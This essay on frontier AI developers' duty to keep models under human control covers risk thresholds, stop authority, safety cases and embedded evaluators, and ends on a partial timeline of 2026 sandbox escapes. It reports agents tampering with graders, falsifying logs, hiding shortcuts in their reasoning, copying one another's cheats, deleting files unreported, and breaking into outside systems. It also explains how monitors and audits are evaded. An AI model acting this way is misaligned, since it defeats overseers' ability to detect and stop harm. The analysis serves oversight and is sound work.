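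Finding out whether a model is under the ceiling is harder. Aircraft engineers can test a valve thousands of times and calculate how often three of them will fail together, but even their safety analyses can be wrong. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react quickly if its new flight-control software malfunctioned, and in two crashes the crews could not regain control. AI developers can't calculate a model's risk the way engineers do for a valve because, as Häggström notes, no number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. If a developer reports a one-in-a-million risk, the figure mostly reflects the developer's own confidence.

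### Waiting until control is shown

If nobody can measure the risk, a developer could instead wait until it can show that the system would stay under human control. Häggström's demand for meaningful guarantees comes close to this. The standard's great merit is that ignorance counts against going ahead, whereas under Hand's formula a company that knows nothing about a danger can put in a small P and proceed.

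The standard is impossible to meet literally, because nobody can prove that a complex system will never escape control. It could also keep useful and fairly harmless systems from the people who need them. So "shown" has to mean shown to some level of confidence, and choosing that level brings back part of the problem of setting a ceiling. Someone other than the developer should judge whether the evidence is good enough.

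A developer also has to run a model to test it, and Häggström points out that this already exposes the testing team to a system that might manipulate them. The bar should therefore apply in stages, with the developer showing at each stage only enough control for the next one. Before training, the developer needs good reason to think it can contain the resulting model. Before its own staff use the model widely, it needs test results from an isolated setting, and before release, it needs evidence from that internal use.

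### Matching the standard to the harm

These standards conflict much less if each applies to a different kind of harm. When people can repair the damage and the company can pay for it, Hand's formula is a sensible guide, provided that L includes everyone's losses and the company compensates strangers even when it was careful. Requiring proof of control before every release of a shopping assistant would not be worth the expense.

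If a system could cause harm that nobody could undo or compensate for, its developer should not go ahead until it has shown that it can control the system well enough to keep the risk below a limit set by someone else. It should then keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If informed people disagree widely about the probability of harm, the developer should not choose the estimate that lets it release on time.

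In the six-week example, the revenue matters less than why the model switches off its monitoring. If the model can reach only a retailer's product listings, the company may weigh the cost of the delay against the likely damage, and pay for whatever goes wrong. If the model can copy itself to servers outside the company, and nobody can yet show that they would find the copies, the $7.85 billion does not justify releasing it. If the safety team still has no answer after six weeks, the company must keep waiting.

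## What a company must do inside its own walls

A frontier developer makes most of its decisions about control before the public can use a model. It decides whether to start training, which rules to train into the model, who may halt the work, and how soon the finished model may help build its successor. At every stage it must also contain its models and monitor what they do. *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines OpenAI's arrangements.

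### Danger levels set before training

A company can decide in advance which capabilities would make it add safeguards or stop, or it can judge each model when it is ready. Waiting gives it the latest evidence, but the people judging would have spent months on the model and would want to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare deciding in advance to the way stock exchanges halt trading at a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Rules written in advance can miss a danger, so companies need to revise them. But if a revision lets a nearly finished model through, the company should have to explain the change.

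OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into three tiers by the risk of losing control of them:

- **Tier 1.** The model can finish complicated tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to.
- **Tier 2.** The model does an expert's work and can reliably evade detection, for instance by planting flaws in software that survive expert review.
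- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

The top tier is hard to use as a warning, because a model that belongs there may look well behaved. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and treats a model as over the threshold when the company cannot rule that out. This is the right approach, and OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI made that judgement on 7 August and then tightened its monitoring. It confirmed the rating on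 1 September in *Path to Astra*, so waiting for confirmation would have meant 25 more days of weaker monitoring.

The framework is less convincing in other respects. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and puts no number on "acceptable" risk. The definition of loss of control covers models that evade their developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that wrecked a hospital's records while following its user's orders might fit neither description. The framework's clearest prohibition applies to deployment, although a model can do harm during training. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a danger, but in August the company said it needed an approach that went beyond that framework and covered all of training.

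Anthropic's safety policy was originally stricter. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

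One of Anthropic's danger thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Under the policy, Anthropic then plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for security threats and misbehaving insiders, run systematic alignment tests, and report what it finds. These measures are useful, but none of them requires a pause. Anthropic did delay its next training run that month, but voluntarily. A company whose threshold triggers only more monitoring and reporting still needs a separate rule for stopping.

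Faster research shows up in test scores only after the research is over, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's confidential figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated from the figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody should expect a clear signal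 at a factor of exactly two, so letting expectations count, as Anthropic does, is better than waiting for proof.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert level for a model's ability to reason about its own situation and act stealthily. A model reaches that level when DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Like OpenAI's top tier, this threshold has the advantage of treating the company's ignorance as a reason for caution.

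Before training starts, a company should write down which test results would halt the run, who will judge them, and which safeguards must already work. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, but companies can do this without a law. If a company keeps moving its thresholds as its models approach them, or if crossing one never changes what it does next, the thresholds are not working. Terms that loosen once a rival has released a similar model, as Fortune (2025) reported of OpenAI's, are another reason for doubt.

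### Rules for the model

Once training starts, the company has to decide how the model should behave towards the people in charge of it. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code for its models and invited comments for six weeks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the code's four constraints are that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, widen its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors.

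Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rules out resisting shutdown, but it relies more on explanation. The January 2026 version allows Claude to object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but not to use deception or sabotage to get its way. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values that it can't detect. People need to be able to correct such a model even when it is confident it is right.

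Short prohibitions are easier to test than explanations, and they leave a model less room to argue its way around them. Explanations may help more in situations nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But a model that accepts shutdown only because an argument convinced it might later be convinced by a better argument against it. A company therefore has good reason to want a firm rule about shutdown as well as an explanation.

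Some of Microsoft's four rules are much easier to check than others. To test the rule on shutdown, a company can interrupt a model mid-task and see what it does. The rule on scope works only if somebody has stated the scope. The invented company told its night-time agent to keep the tests passing, and no one could say whether contacting an outside address broke that instruction.

The rule against new goals can't be taken literally, because an agent repairing a website must adopt the goal of finding the fault, and perhaps of reading the server's logs. The sensible reading is that an agent may adopt goals that serve its task and stay within its permissions, but must drop them when the task ends. Microsoft should say so, because otherwise every useful agent breaks the rule and the company will get used to ignoring breaches.

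The rule against hidden reasoning is the hardest to enforce, because a model that hides its reasoning well leaves no evidence. OpenAI's framework already accounts for models that can evade monitoring of their written reasoning.

These rules have little effect unless training instils them, because a model's behaviour depends on what its training rewarded. Training can easily reward breaking a rule. If a company rewards an agent whenever its software passes a test, and the agent discovers that it can pass by editing the test, each further round of training makes it more likely to cheat. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that was grading them and falsified their activity logs. A public document forbidding this would not have been enough to stop them.

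The remedy is to change what training rewards. OpenAI says it is improving the systems that score its models so that they catch and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about what they have done. This can also fail, because a model may learn to avoid only the misconduct that the scoring system detects.

A written rule still helps people inside and outside the company. Testers know what to look for, employees can object when a manager wants to release a model that breaks the rule, and outsiders can see if the company later weakens it. The text can also become part of training, as Anthropic's constitution has. A company should publish each rule with the test it uses and how often the model failed, because a rule alone doesn't show how the model behaves.

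A rule that models must accept shutdown is not enough, because a model can obey every order to stop and still do serious damage before anyone gives one.

### Who can stop the work

Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt training, testing or release. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every company three questions about it. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

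They expect an answer to contain a named decision owner, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else could measure, and a stopping procedure that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If the company has never stopped anything, it should say so. They chose these plain details because a press office can easily write "safety is our highest priority" but can't make up a named person who halted a training run on a particular date.

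The company could give this authority to its chief executive, who can act quickly and has the rank to enforce the order. But chief executives also answer for revenue and release dates. A committee has more knowledge, but each member may assume that someone else has looked into the worrying result. The company could also let any one of several people stop the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention rocket launches, where a single "no-go" holds the countdown, and Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop production without being punished.

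The Toyota rule suits emergencies best. Stopping an agent for an hour by mistake does little harm, so many people should be able to do it, including the network technician in the invented company. Restarting it is more dangerous, so a named senior person should have to approve it and give reasons. For planned decisions, such as starting a large training run, the company has time to let people challenge the plan properly, and it should make one person responsible for the result.

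When a company names one person as responsible, a manager with a title but no real power may take the blame for a decision that the whole company pushed through. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this with a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. Later reviews should judge the decision by what people knew when they made it. Otherwise managers will avoid hard decisions to protect their records, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

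The record also has to cover the smaller decisions a company makes before release, perhaps hundreds of them, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. If the company names an owner only for the release decision, that person may be approving something that is already very hard to stop.

OpenAI's recent arrangements are a partial answer. The company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), but it can take people longer to give that order. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these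 targets, a dangerous agent could run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, because raising the alert and checking for a false alarm could take 30 minutes each.

The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because doubt leads to a pause. OpenAI has also paused work in practice. After its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it suspended some research immediately. It later paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But in its account, OpenAI gives the decision to three teams and doesn't name a person with the final say. Someone needs that authority in case the research team wants to continue and the security team does not.

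Publishing the names of the people who hold each power would also help when a company reorganises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders would have learned more from a published list of who held which powers before and after July than from either statement.

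Agents that are already running need owners too. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they treat the figure as rough, and a vendor of control tools paid for the survey. The expiry date is the best part of the proposal, because it stops an agent even if everyone has forgotten about it. If the night-time agent's permission had expired after 30 days, the agent would have stopped in April unless somebody had renewed it.

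A person with the power to say no also needs time to judge whether to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two durations for each new generation of models. The first runs from the start of training until the models are ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance.

Suppose a company takes eight months to build a model and five to check it. AI then helps it build the next one in four months, but checking still takes five. If the company starts each model as soon as the last is built, it will finish the next model a month before it finishes checking the previous one. After three more generations at that pace, with one team reviewing the models in order, the checkers will be four months behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings of this kind "review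 debt".

The two durations do not show whether a model is safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. A company can also shorten the checking time by asking easier questions, or the building time by starting the clock late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to a rule, published beforehand, about which checks must be complete before the next step begins. They think publication would reveal little to competitors because it concerns governance and not capabilities. That seems too optimistic about the building time, which would show a rival how fast the company is moving. A company worried about this could give the exact figure to an outside supervisor and publish only whether checking had fallen behind.

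### When AI builds AI

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt and that Anthropic calls its measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

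Waiting 14 days to use a new model delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research a third faster, researchers using it could make up the lost work in three and a half days. The delay is the length of the wait multiplied by one minus the ratio of the old research speed to the new. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the delay is 12.6 days.

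| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research a third faster | Delay if it makes research ten times as fast | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 12.6 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 15 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 81 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that each model has to help build the next and that training takes no time, so the real numbers would be lower. By these simple calculations, a waiting period delays progress little while models improve gradually and more when a model makes a sudden leap, which is when people most need time. It also prevents a chain of models from improving one another within days. But a limit of 26 generations a year is very loose, because a single generation now takes months. For now, the 14-day wait mainly gives people a chance to look at each model before using it in the research.

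Two weeks is long enough to run tests that the company has already prepared and to fix faults it already understands. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer while it secured its research systems. But two weeks is too short to understand and fix an unexpected problem. OpenAI's engineers did not understand the agent traffic of May 2026 until about two months later. A 14-day wait would have ended well before then, and a 60-day wait might have ended just as they were working it out. A 90-day wait would probably have been long enough.

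Outside review can take even longer. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's models as of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. METR did not spend all of that time on the review, and a team that already had access could work faster, but we can't assume that an independent examiner starting from nothing could finish in two weeks. The case for the legal proposal of 60 to 90 days is therefore much stronger than the case for Anthropic's own practice, and Anthropic owes the public an explanation for the difference.

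The rule also has loopholes. Somebody has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", and a company could release several small improvements that each seem too minor to count. Training also has no clear end, and a partly trained model may already be useful for research. It is sensible to let safety teams use the new model at once, because it may be the best available tool for finding security flaws, but a model that can find mistakes in a training program for them can do the same for the people building the next model. The company should settle these questions before it has a promising new model, and should record every exception.

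Anthropic has also delayed the first main stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

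A six-week delay can do a lot for security. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are now following. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The Straits Times credits the delay with helping that work. Security teams know what a fixed flaw looks like and can count the flaws that remain, but nobody can say how long alignment will take, because researchers do not yet understand the problem. The more than 100 people now moving may also need much of the six weeks to learn the work.

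For that reason, the most valuable part of the announcement is Anthropic's statement that it will extend the delay if its progress by January is not good enough. This ties the delay to a result instead of a date. But Anthropic alone will judge its progress, at a time when its staff will be eager to start. It could make the promise much stronger by publishing, before January, which security tests the new systems must pass and which alignment questions it must answer.

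OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes these limits as changing over time. A capability limit addresses a danger that waiting periods do not prevent, because a company that waits 90 days between models can still, after a few years, have a system that nobody can control. But it requires a way to measure how far a system has surpassed people, and someone who can tell the company to stop.

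Until there is such a measure, a company can combine a minimum wait with a list of checks. Before it uses a new model to help build the next one, it should wait at least 60 days, complete the tests chosen in advance, and have a named person confirm in writing that no serious finding remains unexplained. If the checks take longer than 60 days, the company should wait until they are finished.

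## How outsiders can check that the duty is met

A company can say that its off switch works, that its model accepts shutdown and that its monitors catch misbehaviour. Outsiders usually cannot test these claims themselves, so they have to decide what evidence to ask for and what to conclude if the company does not have it.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can be on the company to show that people can control its system, or on critics to show that people can't. Who has the burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with a new model. In that case, the company has to wait if the burden is its own and may go ahead otherwise.

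The company should carry the burden of proof because it creates the danger and holds most of the evidence. Critics would also find it hard to prove their case safely, since the clearest evidence that a model can escape would come from it actually doing so.

Nobody can prove that an agent will never break out, so the company only has to support a specific claim, such as that the agent cannot reach the internet from its test environment, to a level of confidence fixed beforehand. The company can fairly object to critics who always ask for one more test. Once it has published its argument, critics should say which step fails or which evidence is missing.

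The nonprofit evaluator METR has done roughly this with Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, a finding that did not require METR to show that the conclusion was false.

The burden is harder for a company to meet before release. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk was very low. But METR found some of the supporting claims weak, and relied partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without incident. Such use is reasonable evidence about a released model, but it cannot justify the decision to release because it comes afterward.

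### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator must make the argument, and a regulator checks it for flaws.

Suppose the invented company from earlier wants to restart its night-time agent. It claims that the agent is very unlikely to damage anyone else's computers, and gives three supporting claims:

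- The agent can reach the internet only through a gateway that blocks unapproved addresses. In tests, the gateway failed on one night in 1,000.
- A monitor alerts the technician on duty if the agent tries to get out. In drills, it missed 2% of attempts.
- After an alert, the technician can stop the agent before it does serious damage. In drills, this always worked.

Damage can then happen only if the gateway and the monitor both fail on the same night. Multiplying one in 1,000 by 2% gives one night in 50,000, or about once in 137 years.

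The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the gateway and the monitor accept the same administrator password, and on one night in 2,000 the agent finds it. The agent can then open the gateway and disable the monitor, so the risk is at least 25 times what the company calculated. Testing the gateway more often would not reveal this. The argument would also fail if the agent could recognise a drill, because the 2% would then describe only its behaviour in drills.

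A good safety case therefore states what would prove it wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that anyone who calls a system safe should say what would show it to be unsafe. The invented company could promise to stop the agent if the monitor misses more than 2% of attempts in any surprise drill, and an outsider could check whether it kept the promise.

Real safety arguments can fail for equally mundane reasons. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. During those eleven months, any safety case that assumed the filters covered every conversation would have been wrong, however well they worked elsewhere.

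Companies often publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, while a risk report estimates the danger and may conclude that it is too high. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written for practice, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. The Next Web notes that in February the company had called the risk "very low".

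Numbering the claims helps readers see how they depend on one another. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, they could be hiding both abilities and bad aims, which would weaken two of the claims at once, just as sharing a password weakened both the gateway and the monitor.

METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, and the reviewers say Anthropic's feedback did not change their conclusions.

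A company can argue that the risk is low because its models are unable to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop them, or because training has left them with no inclination to try. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, and they relied mainly on the models' limited abilities.

They had less confidence in the other two grounds, the models' good intentions and the safeguards. They could not rely much on good intentions because they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

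If a model is safe only because it is unable to do harm, its safety does not show that its developer could control a more capable one. The July models may have been safe enough to run, but METR's agreement does not extend to more capable models, and Anthropic expects its models to improve quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce our estimate from 20% to only about 14%. If the methods produced a "low" rating just 5% of the time when the risk was high, our estimate should fall to about 1%. A company should therefore test its methods on models it has deliberately made dangerous, and publish how many it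 caught.

### When the measure improves and the evidence gets worse

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a company penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards it still takes 100 but mentions only 40.

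Anyone relying on the model's written reasoning now misses 60 shortcuts instead of 10. The result still looks like a success because the number of shortcuts openly discussed in that reasoning has fallen by more than half.

A model that is penalised when its writing reveals misbehaviour can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing. Reported misbehaviour can therefore fall more than actual misbehaviour. When a company reports such a fall, outsiders should ask whether it used the same measure to train the model. If it did, they need other evidence, such as a check of what the model did to the files.

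Audits of a model's actions can have a similar effect. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds that stronger auditing leads agents that still break the rules to hide their violations better. The paper starts from the standard economic result that a penalty deters misconduct if its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain.

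For example, if an agent gains one point by cheating and the company audits one run in 100, the penalty has to exceed 100 points. The company can easily set it that high in training. If the agent can hide the evidence from nine audits in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 points. If it can always erase the evidence, no penalty is large enough. The company then has to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains by cheating, for instance by giving it credit for stopping.

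Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can work if the evidence survives and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the company will check. So outsiders have reason to ask a company where it keeps its logs and whether its agents can alter them.

### What cheating rates show

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

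InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic got the seven best scores. The table shows some of the cheating rates, and the chance that a model would cheat at least once if every task carried the same independent risk.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 10 tasks | At least one cheat in 100 tasks |
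|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% | over 99% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are useful because an outside company ran the same tests on every model and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The gap between the best and worst models is also too large to be an accident of scoring. A bank would need a very good reason to give an agent with a rate above 50% access to its accounts.

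Low rates are harder to interpret. A model that never cheats in 24 scenarios but cheats a fifth of the time in the 25th would also score 0.8%, and that scenario might be the one that resembles a customer's work. The rates do not measure how much damage each cheat does, and a rare cheat by a very capable model may do more than frequent ones by a weak model. Tests can also miss cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for it, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the institute's rates as lower bounds for that reason.

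An agent may also behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching the first cheat was not enough to stop others from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on single agents is therefore not a reliable guide for a customer who runs hundreds of them together.

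Gray Swan measures how a model behaves, but human control also depends on the people overseeing it. A model that cheats in half its runs in a sealed test environment with someone watching may be under better control than one that cheats once in 125 runs on a hospital's servers with nobody watching. Low cheating rates can support one step of a safety case, but the case also needs evidence that people would notice a cheat and stop it.

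### Evaluators inside the company

That evidence is mostly inside the company, which is the main argument for embedded evaluators. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, points out that a misaligned model could do harm inside a company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Tests of the finished model reveal little about earlier harm or these procedures. The argument is sound, though Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself.

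When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he said they would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

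Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step in September. The companies that signed the White House accord also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Outside scrutiny can help even before the outsiders find anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting records of its models' test runs for METR, the company found a set that its own search had missed. One of these records showed a Claude model breaking into a real organisation's system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

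When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. By November, METR had access to much more information.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and the model itself for 10 working days | Review and edit it |
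| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| November, on the speed of AI research | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Redact private information |

Under the November terms, readers still need to be able to trust METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. That is much better than undisclosed editing, but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

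In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work.

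METR's October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, because it published unwelcome criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed. But staffing is a fair worry, because six people cannot follow everything that thousands of employees and their agents do. Several evaluators would help with both problems, particularly if they ran repeatable tests. A second team could then check the first one's results, even if everyone in the field knows everyone else.

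Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. METR did its September evaluation unpaid, and Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they examine nor depend on it financially. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose by being critical. But someone has to pay its staff, and donations may not support permanent teams at every frontier developer. British banks pay a levy that funds their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, and a bank that dislikes its findings cannot hire a different one. AI companies could pay into a common fund on similar terms, provided someone else chose the evaluators.

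Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power. A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, and the bank cannot withdraw the supervisor's access. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They add that bank supervision also began by agreement, before laws made it binding.

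Suppose METR's team finds that Anthropic's monitors do not cover a new training run, and Anthropic starts the run anyway. The team can complain to senior managers. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team can also publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. If Anthropic redacts details, the team can disclose that it did so. The team cannot halt the run, which might be over before the report comes out. If the team resigned in protest, nobody from METR would be there to observe Anthropic.

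A company could give its evaluators more power by contract, without waiting for a law. It could agree not to end their access during a review, and to let them announce immediately that they have made a serious objection, even if the details have to wait. It could also agree to pause the disputed work until a named executive has answered the objection in writing and a fixed period, perhaps a week, has passed. These terms would let the board and the public hear about a real danger while someone could still stop the work, though a mistaken objection would delay the company by about a week.

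## How the companies' conduct in the 2026 incidents measures up

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. To judge a company's conduct, we need to know whether it could have foreseen the danger, whether its precautions were proportionate, how soon it noticed the break-in, who could stop the test, how openly it reported what happened, and what it changed afterwards.

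### What OpenAI's agents did

AI companies test how well a new model can hack to learn which safeguards it will need. OpenAI ran such tests with the usual safeguards off and tried to seal the agents off from the internet. Many of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

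| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left one another messages in a shared software store during training, and got onto the internet | A team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the store during a hacking test | Investigated an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
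| 8–13 July | Got onto the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Did not notice the attack |
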